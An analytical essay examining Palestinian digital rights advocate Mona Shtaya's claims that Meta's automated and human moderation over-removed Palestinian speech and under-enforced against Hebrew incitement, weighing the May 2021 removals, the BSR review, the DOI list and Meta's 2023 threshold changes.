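# Mona Shtaya on automated content moderation and the over-removal of Palestinian speech

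## Mona Shtaya, automated moderation and the removals of May 2021

Mona Shtaya is a Palestinian digital rights advocate who campaigns against what she regards as discriminatory moderation by social media companies, above all Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. She holds a master's degree in social media and digital communication from the University of Westminster and did community outreach for Transparency Palestine, the national chapter of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. In 2017 she joined the advisory board of 7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, a Palestinian digital rights group, according to BuildPalestine's *Mona Shtaya*, a 2021 speaker biography. She spoke for 7amleh to the press in May 2021 and later became its advocacy and communications manager. She has since moved to Digital Action, which campaigns to hold technology companies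 to account. Digital Action's *Team*, an undated page, lists her as campaigns and partnerships director for the Middle East and North Africa and corporate engagement lead (older biographies have "manager" instead of "director"), and the organisation was still publishing her work in October 2025. She is also a non-resident scholar at the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, and a former fellow of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP), according to TIMEP's *Mona Shtaya*.

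Shtaya argues that Meta wrongly removes Arabic and Palestinian posts while leaving Hebrew incitement against Palestinians online. She made this argument in May 2021, when hundreds of posts about evictions in Jerusalem disappeared within days and the companies blamed technical faults. Moderation has several parts that fail in different ways, but many people blamed "the algorithm" for the removals.

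### How a post comes down

Far more posts appear on Facebook and Instagram than people could read, so enforcement often starts with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. When a post scores above a confidence threshold set by the company, the system can delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 posts in a batch of 1,000 break a rule. Lowering the threshold might raise the number of violations removed from 35 to 45 and the number of innocent posts removed from 5 to 40. If the classifier is less accurate in a particular dialect, catching the same share of violations in that dialect means removing more innocent posts.

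A blocklist is cruder. The platform hides or restricts the listed words or hashtags wherever they occur, without calculating a score or considering the surrounding text.

Human reviewers handle cases that the software passes on and posts that users report. They need to know the language, and often the dialect. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct in May 2021. Meta staff told BSR that the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days and that the company had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. Even at a constant error rate, a tenfold rise in cases would have led to ten times as many mistakes.

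When Meta removes content, it can also record a strike against the account, and accumulated strikes lead to restrictions. BSR explains that Meta ranked breaches of its policy on dangerous organisations as more severe than incitement to violence or hate speech, so praise for a listed group could bring a heavier penalty than a call to violence. The heavier penalties included longer restrictions and limits on creating advertisements. The lighter ones made an account harder to find in search or placed its posts lower in feeds. Meta told users about the search penalty but not about the lower placement, and users call such unannounced loss of reach shadow banning. Meta cancelled a strike and its penalties when the user appealed and won, but without an appeal the strike stayed, even if the removal was a mistake.

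Shtaya accuses Meta of over-enforcing its rules against Palestinians, by removing posts or penalising accounts that broke no rule. She also accuses it of under-enforcing them against Hebrew speakers who incite against Palestinians, by leaving up posts that do break the rules.

Much of the dispute concerns Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which restricts speech about groups and people on a list the company keeps. Human Rights Watch, which published its findings on the May removals in October 2021, explained that the list draws on the United States' designations of foreign terrorist organisations, and that some of the designated groups, including the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine and Hamas, are political parties as well as armed organisations. Under the policy, Facebook was to remove praise or support for these groups even when a post did not advocate violence.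 The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National reported that Facebook also applied the policy to *shaheed*, "martyr", an everyday Palestinian word for anyone Israeli forces have killed.

Shtaya cited the list as part of her case in *When content moderation is selective* (2023), an article for the Columbia Journalism Review. By her count, a leaked version contained forty-eight Palestinian individuals and organisations and only two Israeli names. She added that Palestinian media mix English letters or symbols into the Arabic names of parties to avoid moderation. The count alone does not prove bias, since a list that follows American law will reproduce American judgements about who is a terrorist. But the imbalance makes it likely that ordinary political talk will trigger the policy much more often in Arabic than in Hebrew.

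Software found nearly everything that Facebook treated as a likely breach. In figures that Human Rights Watch cites, the company reported that from April to June 2021 its tools detected 99.7 percent of such content under the DOI policy before any person flagged it. For hate speech the rate was 97.6 percent on Facebook and 95.1 percent on Instagram. These proactive detection rates measure how often software found a post before a user reported it, not how accurately posts were judged. Innocent posts that the software caught and the company wrongly classed as violations would raise the rates.

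Software is also poor at recognizing context. Human Rights Watch cites a former head of the BBC's Arabic news service who condemned Osama bin Laden in a Facebook post. Facebook's algorithms reportedly misclassified the post as support for bin Laden, and the company blocked him from livestreaming shortly before a public appearance.

### Sheikh Jarrah and the missing posts

In April 2021 protests began over the pending eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem where Jewish settlers claimed the land. Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa mosque on 7 May, and on 10 May the unrest grew into fighting between Israel and armed groups in Gaza that lasted eleven days.

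Palestinians used social media to document all this, and from about 6 May their material began to disappear. On Instagram "it was mostly content takedown, even archives from older stories were deleted", Shtaya told the Thomson Reuters Foundation journalist Maya Gebeily, while most of the Twitter cases were account suspensions. The National also reported removed Facebook posts, blocked livestreams from Sheikh Jarrah, and graphic-content warnings on text-only Instagram posts. Sada Social, another Palestinian digital rights group, identified at least 50 suspended Twitter accounts that had shared information about the neighbourhood. Twitter also restricted the account of the Palestinian-American writer Mariam Barghouti, then restored it and apologised for a mistake.

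The companies quickly blamed technical errors. Instagram said that an automated update had made re-shared content appear to be missing, and that the fault had also affected posts about Colombia and about indigenous communities in the United States and Canada. Both Instagram and Twitter told Gebeily, for *Instagram, Twitter blame glitches for deleting Palestinian posts*, that accounts had been "suspended in error by our automated systems" and that they had resolved the issue. Twitter told The National that an automated spam filter was at fault. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that many users thought the company had targeted their posts or hashtags, but that "this bug wasn't related to the content itself".

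CJR's *Social networks accused of censoring Palestinian content* (2021) reported that Shtaya called the explanation "neither logical nor convincing". Her main reason was that complaints continued after Instagram said it had patched the fault by the morning of Friday 7 May. "It's supposed to be done but we are still receiving reports," she told Gebeily the following Monday. According to the press digest that 7amleh (2021) compiled that week, she said the same to Al Jazeera and added that the removals were part of a larger and much older problem.

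Complaints made after a repair do not by themselves show that there was another problem, because people may notice an old loss late and a company may restore material slowly. One case in Gebeily's report is harder to explain in these ways. Hind Khoudary, a Palestinian journalist in Turkey, found on Thursday 6 May that posts about Sheikh Jarrah were not loading from her Instagram archive. Some came back on Friday afternoon, but her screenshots showed others still missing, including material from as recently as Saturday, the day after the patch. Either the repair was incomplete or there was another cause. Facebook soon admitted that it had also mistakenly restricted hashtags for the al-Aqsa mosque, an error it described as unrelated to the first.

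*Narratives and Social Media* (Shtaya, 2021), an article for the Tahrir Institute that June, treats the continuing complaints as evidence of "a fundamental problem, not a recent 'glitch'". This is a stronger claim than the one about timing. Because the complaints continued, a single short fault cannot be the whole explanation, but the rest could have come from policy, classifiers, overworked reviewers or a run of separate accidents.

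### What 7amleh counted

Most of the numbers in the public debate came from 7amleh, which logged complaints from people whose posts or accounts had been affected and raised the cases with the platforms. By Monday 10 May it had received more than 200 complaints related to Sheikh Jarrah. It documented 500 cases from 6 to 19 May, 85 percent of them on Meta's platforms, according to Shtaya. By the end of the month the total was 668, including more than 250 about Instagram, according to a report in *Wired* that 7amleh excerpted. These counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

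Human Rights Watch says the 500 cases included removed content, closed accounts, hidden hashtags, reduced reach, deleted archives and restricted access. Others reported very different totals for the same weeks. Sada Social counted more than 700 instances across social networks in May, while Ameer Al-Khatahtbeh, who runs the magazine *Muslim*, counted 12,000 "acts of censorship" on Instagram alone. Differences this large suggest that they were not counting the same thing.

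In her June article, Shtaya reported that 7amleh had appealed 250 cases to Instagram and 175 to Facebook between 6 and 19 May, and that each platform had restored 20 percent. That is about 85 restorations out of 425 appeals, with hundreds of cases still unanswered. Shtaya took the restorations as confirmation that many of the removals were false positives, meaning that the deleted posts had broken no rule. Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, had drawn the same inference in May from the earliest restorations.

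The inference is sound for the restored posts, though some may have been restored because engineers fixed the story fault, not because anyone reconsidered a decision. It does not extend to the other 340. A company that leaves an appeal unanswered has neither admitted an error nor confirmed a violation, and Shtaya did not say how many appeals the companies had refused. In CJR in 2023, she wrote that 7amleh had ultimately restored "many" of the 500 cases, but she gave no number.

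The cases show that more than a handful of errors happened, but not how often. To calculate an error rate, 7amleh would have needed to know how many Palestinian posts Meta had removed in those weeks. It did not know that, or how many of the removals were correct. Five hundred mistakes would mean a broken system if Meta had removed a thousand posts, but a rather accurate one if it had removed a million.

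It is also unclear whether self-reporting overstates or understates the problem. Publicity brings in complaints, and some users will have mistaken an ordinary dip in views for censorship. But many people had never heard of 7amleh, and many could not have known that they had anything to report. In 46 percent of the Instagram takedowns that 7amleh documented, the company gave the user no warning or notice, and in another 20 percent it gave notice but no specific justification. Human Rights Watch looked at the same events and said it could not establish whether each restriction was unjustified, because it lacked the underlying data and Facebook, citing privacy, would not discuss individual cases.

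Complaints from Palestinians also cannot show how the platforms treated Hebrew posts, a comparison that Shtaya's argument needs. She relied on separate monitoring by 7amleh for this, which found fifteen times as much violent discourse against Palestinians in Hebrew between 6 and 21 May as in the same period of 2020. Shtaya wrote that the companies did not remove it. The fifteenfold rise measures how much people wrote, but not the share that the platforms left up.

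The same limits apply to later, larger collections, such as the report on 3,520 cases across Meta's platforms that Arria (2026) described in *Power & Pushback*.

### What "the algorithm" turned out to be

The Instagram story fault was a software error, not a moderation decision by a classifier. BSR, which interviewed Meta's staff and saw internal data, dates it to 5 and 6 May and describes a global failure that stopped people from posting stories containing re-shared posts. Instagram said it affected tens of millions of stories, highlights and archived items around the world. The evidence here favours Mosseri's account over Shtaya's, because a fault that large, spread over unrelated countries, is unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to suppress posts about Sheikh Jarrah. It could still hurt some users more than others, since people who document protests depend on re-sharing one another's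 footage and lost that ability in the week they most needed it.

The #AlAqsa block had a different origin. Instagram hid the Arabic hashtags for Al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest sites, while police were confronting worshippers there. CJR reported at the time that the company's moderation algorithms had mistakenly flagged the name as terrorist content. According to BSR's later account, a worker in Meta's outsourced services was copying terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group under American sanctions. The worker added #AlAqsa to a hashtag blocklist, which removed the tag from search results.

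A person made that mistake, which software then applied everywhere. A second reviewer with some knowledge of Arabic or Islam would probably have prevented it, but better machine learning would not have. BSR treated the episode as a failure of oversight. It is also the clearest link between the removals and the sanctions lists behind the DOI policy, and in that respect it supports Shtaya's wider argument better than the story fault does. The mistake did not require any intent to harm Palestinians, because the list contained many Palestinian names and the people who maintained it did not know which were also the names of mosques.

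Wrongful removals for hate speech come closest to what most people mean by a biased algorithm, and here the cause is least certain. Human Rights Watch documented three posts that Instagram took down as "hate speech or symbols":

- a screenshot of headlines and photographs from three *New York Times* opinion articles, to which the user had added a call on Palestinians to "never concede" their rights;
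- a photograph of a building, with a caption explaining that the user's family had three apartments in it before Israeli missiles struck it on 15 May;
- a political cartoon whose message was that Palestinians are oppressed and are not fighting a religious war.

Instagram reinstated all three after complaints. None of them looks like a borderline case, and a reviewer who had read the caption about the apartments could hardly have mistaken it for hatred of anyone. This suggests that a classifier removed the posts, or that reviewers worked too fast or did not know the language. Human Rights Watch said only that Instagram's "detection or reporting mechanisms" were flawed, which could also cover malicious or mistaken user reports. In the same weeks, Facebook removed a shared Al Jazeera news item under its DOI policy. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found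 that Facebook had been wrong.

Loss of reach is even harder to establish, although users constantly complained about it. BSR names three factors that may have contributed: penalties from earlier strikes, the faults of 5 and 6 May, and emergency measures in which Meta deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly re-shared content in Israel and Palestine. When Human Rights Watch published its findings, Facebook had not publicly acknowledged any such measures there. Users who suspected the company of quietly limiting their posts' reach were therefore partly right, though the measures applied to repeatedly re-shared content regardless of subject.

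Shtaya wrote that moderation of this kind has long-term effects because the platforms' systems "learn to remove this type of content automatically". The mechanism is plausible. Developers train classifiers on past decisions, so if a wrongly removed post stays labelled as a violation, the next version learns to remove similar posts. A successful appeal can correct the label, but most of 7amleh's appeals had not succeeded when she wrote. Her article gives no evidence that Meta's classifiers had learned this way, and an outsider could hardly have obtained any. Human Rights Watch asked Facebook specific questions in June 2021 and got no answers to them. It concluded that technical glitches did not account for the range of restrictions, and it called for an independent audit that would cover automated moderation.

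## The 2022 review that Meta commissioned, and how far it supports her

The Oversight Board recommended an independent audit in September 2021, when it ruled on the Al Jazeera post that Facebook had removed in May. Human Rights Watch asked for one a month later.

A user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers had shared the post on 10 May. It showed two masked men in the headbands of the al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, with the group's ultimatum to Israel to withdraw its forces from al-Aqsa and Sheikh Jarrah by six that evening. The user's only comment was "Ooh". According to the Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post*, another user in Egypt reported it as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa took it down. A routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who spoke no Arabic, relied only on a machine translation, and also found a violation.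 Facebook made the account read-only for three days and barred it from livestreaming and advertising for thirty. After the Board chose the case, Facebook decided that the post contained no praise or support for Hamas and restored it. Al Jazeera's original had stayed online throughout. Facebook could not say why two reviewers had found a violation, because moderators do not have to record their reasons.

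People made both mistakes, after a user report, so the case is weak evidence about automation. Facebook's earlier policy also encouraged removal, because it treated a quotation from a listed person as support unless the user explicitly showed otherwise. The Oversight Board found it understandable that moderators under time pressure might see a violation. Shtaya, discussing the case in CJR in 2023, observed that few Palestinian journalists can take an appeal that far.

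The Board advised Facebook to have a body independent of both sides examine whether its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including automated moderation, was biased. The body was to look at incitement against any target as well as the treatment of Palestinian posts. Meta (2022) later said it had begun planning a review before the Board ruled. It commissioned BSR to do a rapid review rather than a full human rights impact assessment, to save time.

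### What BSR examined and found

BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022 and published its report in September 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the crisis in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also examined individual removals and account restrictions, and analysed moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, including decisions by software and by human reviewers.

Meta supplied the internal data, and BSR judged it too unreliable to publish in detail. The report therefore gives almost no figures, and readers cannot check the size of the differences it describes. BSR also had no "ground truth" for how much enforcement there should have been, because nobody had measured how much rule-breaking content people in Israel and Palestine were posting. BSR could identify mistakes but could not calculate how many removals a fair system would have made.

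Within those limits, the review found that Meta had over-enforced its rules more against Arabic content than against Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language. Proactive detection rates for potentially violating content were also significantly higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed this gap largely to Meta's policies, which incorporated American legal obligations concerning terrorist groups, and to the fact that Meta had a hostile speech classifier (a program that looks for hate speech, incitement and similar content) for Arabic but not for Hebrew.

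The Intercept, which obtained the report before publication, wrote that Meta had deleted Arabic content about the violence at a far greater rate than Hebrew posts. BSR made a narrower claim, comparing wrongful enforcement and detection, and published no overall deletion rates.

BSR concluded that Hebrew content had seen more under-enforcement, but the evidence for this was weaker. Meta had no specific measure of the violations it missed, so BSR relied on documents and interviews. BSR attributed the under-enforcement mainly to the missing classifier and to the loss of Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

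Meta also failed to remove some incitement against Israelis and some praise of Hamas, and it wrongly removed posts by Israelis and restricted their accounts. Groups that track antisemitism told BSR of clear violations that Meta had missed, though BSR could not verify their data.

BSR also singled out "false" strikes, which Meta recorded after removing posts that broke no rules. Because the DOI policy carries heavier penalties, a single error under it could do an activist or journalist far more harm than the loss of one post.

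### How reviewers' mistakes reach the classifier

BSR did not measure the Arabic classifiers' accuracy in each dialect. In one passage it listed a higher error rate for Palestinian Arabic as a possible cause that Meta should investigate, and in another it called lower accuracy likely. It reasoned that the dialect is less common and that the training data come from the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom lacked the necessary language or cultural knowledge. Meta may also have failed to send posts to reviewers who understood the dialect.

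Suppose a reviewer from another Arab country sees a Palestinian post mourning a neighbour as a *shaheed* and marks it as praise for terrorism. A classifier trained on that label will score similar posts higher, as Shtaya warned in 2021. More of those posts are then deleted or sent for review, and reviewers with the same misunderstanding confirm the scores and add more bad examples to the training data. Testing may not expose the problem if developers use labels from the same pool of reviewers, because the classifier will repeat the reviewers' mistakes and look accurate. BSR thought this less of a danger in Hebrew, which is more standardised and whose speakers mostly live in Israel, so reviewers are likely to know the context.

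Even native speakers disagree about what breaks a rule. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of each dialect label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. Models made more errors on the comments that divided the annotators. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice on modesty, while smaller models trained on the labels had fairly similar overall scores but missed implicit sexism. A single accuracy score may therefore not show whether a system removes too much or too little.

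*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) assembles 24,051 short texts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects, including Palestinian. It scores classifiers by F1, a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best model scored 0.97 on Palestinian Arabic at telling safe texts from unsafe ones, the highest of the six varieties, compared with 0.85 on Moroccan. At identifying the type of harm, it scored 0.84 on Palestinian and 0.92 on Egyptian.

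The test barely addresses Shtaya's complaint, though the result looks like good news for Palestinian users. Annotators wrote the texts for the study. All 400 safe Palestinian examples are in the adult content category, and all the unsafe ones are in other categories such as hate speech, bullying and self-harm, so a model could score well by recognising the subject alone. The Palestinian examples include no innocent post about a funeral, a raid or a political party, so the study cannot show how often a classifier would wrongly flag one. It does show that poor accuracy in Palestinian Arabic is not inevitable when developers train a model on examples of the dialect. BSR's suspicion about Meta's own classifiers remains plausible but untested.

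### Why the missing Hebrew classifier matters

A large disparity can arise even when the classifier is accurate. In an invented example, users write 1,000,000 posts in Arabic and 1,000,000 in Hebrew, and 10,000 in each language break the rules. A classifier scans every Arabic post, catches 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other posts, and the company removes every flagged post. For Hebrew, the company waits for users to report posts. It receives 20,000 reports, of which 4,000 are valid, and its reviewers remove the posts in 90 percent of the valid reports and 5 percent of the rest.

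| Invented example | Arabic, classifier | Hebrew, user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts examined | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Violations removed | 8,000 | 3,600 |
| Innocent posts removed | 9,900 | 800 |
| Total removals | 17,900 | 4,400 |
| Violations left up | 2,000 | 6,400 |

The two groups behave identically, yet Arabic speakers lose about twelve times as many innocent posts, and more than three times as many violations stay up in Hebrew. The classifier misjudges 1 percent of the innocent posts it examines, compared with 5 percent for the Hebrew reviewers, but it causes more wrongful removals because it examines nearly everything.

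BSR warned that its comparison took no account of possible differences in how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, because it had no data on this. A higher rate of violations in Arabic would explain more removals, but not more wrongful ones, and BSR's finding was about wrongful removals. If the number of Arabic violations in the example doubles to 20,000, correct removals double to 16,000, but wrongful removals hardly change, at 9,800 (1 percent of the remaining 980,000 posts).

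The model treats all innocent posts as equally easy to judge, which is an important oversimplification. When more people praise an armed group, more people will probably also report on it, quote it, mock it or mourn someone it claims as a member. If the extra violations come with 20,000 such borderline posts, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of them, wrongful removals rise to 13,600. The missing violation rates therefore weaken BSR's comparison somewhat, though a difference in behaviour would have to be very large to account for a gap like the one in the table. BSR did not disclose how large the real gap was.

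### The list and the law

The arithmetic rests on the assumption that platforms should remove posts that break their rules. Much of Shtaya's case is that the rules themselves are unfair, which even a perfect classifier would not fix. If the policy forbids praise of a Hamas official, a more accurate classifier will remove more posts that praise him.

Her main evidence is the leaked DOI list, which has forty-eight Palestinian entries and two Israeli ones. She added in CJR that many of the Palestinian entries are factions and political parties, and that Meta had ignored calls within the Israeli government to designate more militarised groups as terrorist organisations.

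BSR's account of the list largely agrees with hers. As an American company, Meta must obey laws against giving "material support" to organisations that the US State Department designates as terrorist. Such designations around the world focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim, so a policy based on them affects Palestinians and Arabic speakers more, both when Meta applies it correctly and when it makes mistakes. Hamas also governed Gaza, and some Palestinian candidates for office belonged to listed organisations. The policy had no exception for praising a listed body in its role as a government, so a resident of Gaza could break the rule by praising the authorities for repairing a road, a situation that would not arise for someone in Tel Aviv.

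BSR discussed the two Israeli entries in a footnote. Civil society groups had told it that the list omitted violent Israeli extremist organisations and individuals who had committed acts of terror in the past. BSR did not think the two sides needed equal numbers of entries, but it warned that leaving out known Israeli groups might amount to discrimination. This is a better argument than one based on the number of entries alone, because it addresses whether Meta applied the same standard to comparable groups.

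It is disputed whether American law requires Meta to ban praise of designated organisations. The statute concerns support for these organisations, and hosting a stranger's praise of one is not obviously support. The Intercept reported that legal scholars disputed Meta's reading and that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had called the claimed obligation a "fiction". BSR did not go that far, but it wrote of Meta's "interpretation" of its obligations and advised the company to consider removing the ban on praise from its policy. That advice would make little sense if the law plainly required the ban.

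BSR did not work out how much of the disparity came from rules and how much from classifiers. Later figures suggest that the rules matter a great deal. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices* (2026) describes more than 3,500 cases that 7amleh and Utrecht University collected. Novara Media's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (2026) reports that 128 of the 180 journalists' cases in which they could identify the policy fell under the DOI policy, as did 102 of 172 cases involving media outlets. These are collected complaints, not a random sample of removals. The name of the policy also does not show whether Meta applied it correctly, or whether a person or a classifier made the decision.

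### Did the removed posts praise Hamas?

NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that scrutinises human rights groups, rejects the claim that Palestinian speech was over-removed. In *The Influence of Political Advocacy NGOs on Meta's Human Rights Content Moderation* (2023), it describes the May 2021 removals as enforcement against content that promoted violence or praised Hamas, and says advocacy groups then campaigned to have that content permitted.

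The Al Jazeera post is a counterexample, since Facebook itself concluded that it did not praise Hamas. BSR's finding of over-enforcement is a broader counterexample, because BSR used the term for mistaken removals and penalties, not for rules it disliked. But BSR also found posts praising Hamas that Meta had missed.

The best outside evidence on the mixture is Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen's *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025). From 23 May 2021, they asked Arab Facebook users to submit posts that the company had deleted, and kept 448. About 41 percent concerned Palestinian resistance and its figures, including Hamas, and 28 percent concerned Jews or Zionists, usually in hostile terms. Ten Arab annotators then judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that Facebook had removed it. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53 percent of the posts,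 at least seven found one in 33 percent, and neither view reached seven in the rest.

So even Arab readers judged that a third of the sample broke the rules, and they readily identified hatred of Jews as a violation. NGO Monitor is right about a substantial share of the deletions but wrong to describe them all this way. The 53 percent is not an error rate, however, because the users chose what to submit, only 4 percent of the responses came from Palestine, and the annotators had a short summary of the policy, while Meta's moderators had a list of names and detailed instructions. One deleted post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. None of the ten annotators personally wanted it removed, but a moderator enforcing a ban on praise for listed leaders could easily have decided otherwise. Some of the disagreement is therefore about the rule, as Shtaya argues, and not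 about mistakes in applying it.

NGO Monitor's second charge is that advocacy groups steered the review. It points out that Shtaya and the Palestinian prime minister met Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, on 18 May 2021. It also points out that Meta employed former Human Rights Watch staff, and that Shtaya acknowledged at a webinar that 7amleh had spoken to BSR during the review. It quotes Facebook posts in which a 7amleh monitoring officer praised men who had killed Israeli civilians. It complains that BSR did not name its sources, said little about Israeli victims and played down Palestinian violence.

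Such reviews ordinarily consult the people who complain, but BSR did not name those it interviewed, so readers cannot check whether it chose a balanced group. The 7amleh officer's posts are a good reason for caution about 7amleh's judgement of which removals were wrongful, but they matter less for BSR's central findings. The missing Hebrew classifier, the shortage of reviewers and the #AlAqsa block were facts about Meta's operations, which advocates could not have invented. Meta, however, stated in a footnote to its response that publication was not an admission or acceptance of the findings.

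NGO Monitor also objects to BSR's point about Hamas as a government, arguing that such an exception would make moderation impossible wherever a terrorist organisation holds territory. That objection goes too far, since a platform could allow praise for a repaired road and still remove praise for rocket fire. But the distinction would be hard to apply during a war, when the same organisation runs the hospitals and fires the rockets.

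### Unintentional bias and "deliberate censorship"

Shtaya wrote in CJR that the report "proved" that Meta's policies were biased against Palestinians, over-enforced in Palestinian Arabic and under-enforced in Hebrew. BSR reached both conclusions about enforcement, but "proved" is too strong for a review that published almost no data and had no measure of under-enforcement. She also left out the errors against Israeli accounts and BSR's description of the bias as "unintentional".

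BSR defined intentional bias as deliberately treating some people differently, and unintentional bias as the unequal effect of policies that appear neutral or exist for legal reasons. It found various instances of unintentional bias, but no evidence that Meta had sought to harm any group and no racial, ethnic, national or religious animus in the teams responsible.

A month before the report appeared, Shtaya accused Meta of "deliberate censorship of human rights documentation and the Palestinian narrative" in The Intercept's *Facebook Tells Moderators to Allow Graphic Images of Russian Airstrikes*. 7amleh had counted nearly 90 deletions or suspensions connected with Israeli air strikes on Gaza in August 2022. Shtaya said Meta had protected Ukrainians because it "had the political will".

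The comparison is based on internal instructions that The Intercept obtained. Seven times, Meta told moderators not to delete graphic images of Ukrainian civilians killed in Russian attacks. The day after the invasion began, for instance, it told them to leave up a video from the city of Uman in which internal organs were visible, but to add a warning. The documents contained no such exception for Palestinian victims, but did contain one for footage of an Israeli border police officer struck by a petrol bomb.

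The memos show that Meta could preserve documentation of a war when it decided to, but not why it made no similar decision for Gaza. The same exceptions might not have saved the posts in question, either. Meta's spokesperson said the company had removed two of them, one mourning a five-year-old girl killed by an Israeli missile and one showing people pulling bodies from rubble, under the DOI policy, not the rules on graphic violence. She did not answer when asked how such images promoted terrorism. Meta had also relaxed the DOI policy for Ukraine, by lifting restrictions on speech about the Azov Battalion, a far-right unit of the Ukrainian military. That is the closer parallel, although Meta had more legal room there because Azov, unlike Hamas, was not on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations.

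BSR reviewed only May 2021, so it never tested the comparison with Ukraine. Advocates have another objection to its finding on intent. Civil society groups, including 7amleh, supported much of BSR's work in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). But they objected to how it handled the distinction between intentional and unintentional bias, noting that 7amleh had documented some of the problems for years. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, an international digital rights group, made the argument more directly to Hendrix (2024) in *A Perspective on Meta's Moderation of Palestinian Voices*. She did not accept that the discrimination was unintentional when advocates had long pointed it out to Meta and "they continue to choose not to address it".

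BSR and Fatafta mean different things by intent. BSR looked for a wish to favour or harm a group, while Fatafta holds a company responsible for harm that it knows about and allows to continue. Her standard is reasonable for a business of Meta's size. It fits Meta's decisions about which languages would get a hostile speech classifier, since by May 2021 the company had built one for Arabic and none for Hebrew. It fits less well when a mosque was confused with an armed group, which nobody chose to do. If Meta knew about the consequences of its decisions and left them in place, it would be culpable. But calling this "deliberate censorship" of a Palestinian narrative requires evidence of purpose, and neither BSR's review nor the Ukraine memos contained any.

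## Hebrew classifiers, lowered thresholds and reduced visibility, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza, Meta deliberately set a stricter filter for comments from the Palestinian territories than for those from the rest of the region, and defended the distinction. Shtaya included the filter in a wider case against the company in *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (2023), an article for the Middle East Institute dated 13 November. She discussed the subject again in an October 2024 podcast interview, Front Line Defenders' *All about Digital Rights with Mona Shtaya*. Most of her new facts came from journalists, some of whom had seen Meta's internal documents, and she does not always retell them exactly.

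### A classifier marked "Complete"

BSR had advised Meta to keep developing a Hebrew hostile speech classifier, which the company lacked in May 2021. In a September 2023 progress update, Meta (2023) marked this recommendation "Complete", saying it had launched a classifier that detected hostile speech in Hebrew and acted on it. The update included no accuracy figures or details of where on Facebook or Instagram the classifier ran. By Meta's definition, "Complete" covered "full or partial implementation" and meant that the company would not report further on the matter.

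On 21 October the Wall Street Journal published Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). The reporters had seen internal documents, and wrote that Meta's automated tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. Shtaya wrote, more specifically, that Meta had admitted internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data.

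A Meta representative told Jewish Insider (2026) that classifiers of that generation needed "a ton of data", both violating and innocent, before they could recognise patterns. Hebrew has about 10 million speakers and Arabic about 400 million, so Hebrew examples were bound to be scarcer. Meta could therefore have launched a Hebrew classifier, as it said, and still judged it unfit for Instagram comments. But anyone who read "Complete" in September would have assumed that more protection was in place than actually existed in October.

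In the interview, Shtaya said the classifier was "basically not working". That goes beyond her earlier account, which concerned comments on one platform. The gap in comments still mattered a great deal, because Meta itself saw hostility surge there that month.

7amleh's *Digital Suppression During War* (2023) gives examples of Hebrew content that stayed up. Some users added "Death to Arabs" to their Facebook profile names, and a hashtag calling for Gaza's erasure remained active on Instagram. 7amleh also complained that Meta hid the Arabic hashtag for "Al-Aqsa Flood" but not the Hebrew one for "Swords of Iron". This comparison is weaker because the first is Hamas's name for an attack that Meta had designated as terrorism, while the second is Israel's name for its military campaign. A stronger comparison comes from the Palestinian radio station 24FM, whose editor said that it published the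 same news in Arabic, English and Hebrew, and that Meta restricted only the Arabic version.

According to L'Orient Today's *The Guardian: Meta's disparity in moderating Hebrew vs. Arabic content*, The Guardian reported in August 2024 that Meta did not use the same processes to check the accuracy of its moderation in Hebrew as in Arabic. Meta denied this. Its September 2023 update had described an accuracy programme that "extends across all markets and policy areas". A programme can cover every market and still sample some much less thoroughly, so the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. If The Guardian was right, Meta had no sound way of knowing how well its Hebrew classifier worked, even where it was switched on.

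### From 80 percent to 25

Meta's system normally hid a comment as hostile only if its confidence that the comment broke the rules was at least 80 percent. After 7 October, Instagram saw a five- to tenfold increase in comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a summary of the Journal's report. Meta lowered the threshold to 40 percent for those places and for Syria and Egypt, and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories alone.

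These percentages came from the Journal, which reported that the system hid comments. US senator Elizabeth Warren described the Journal's account in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December. Shtaya reported the percentages correctly but wrote that the system would "remove" comments, and 7amleh wrote that the 25 percent threshold applied to taking down "Arabic/Palestinian content" in general. The filter also depended on the user's location, not on the language of the comment.

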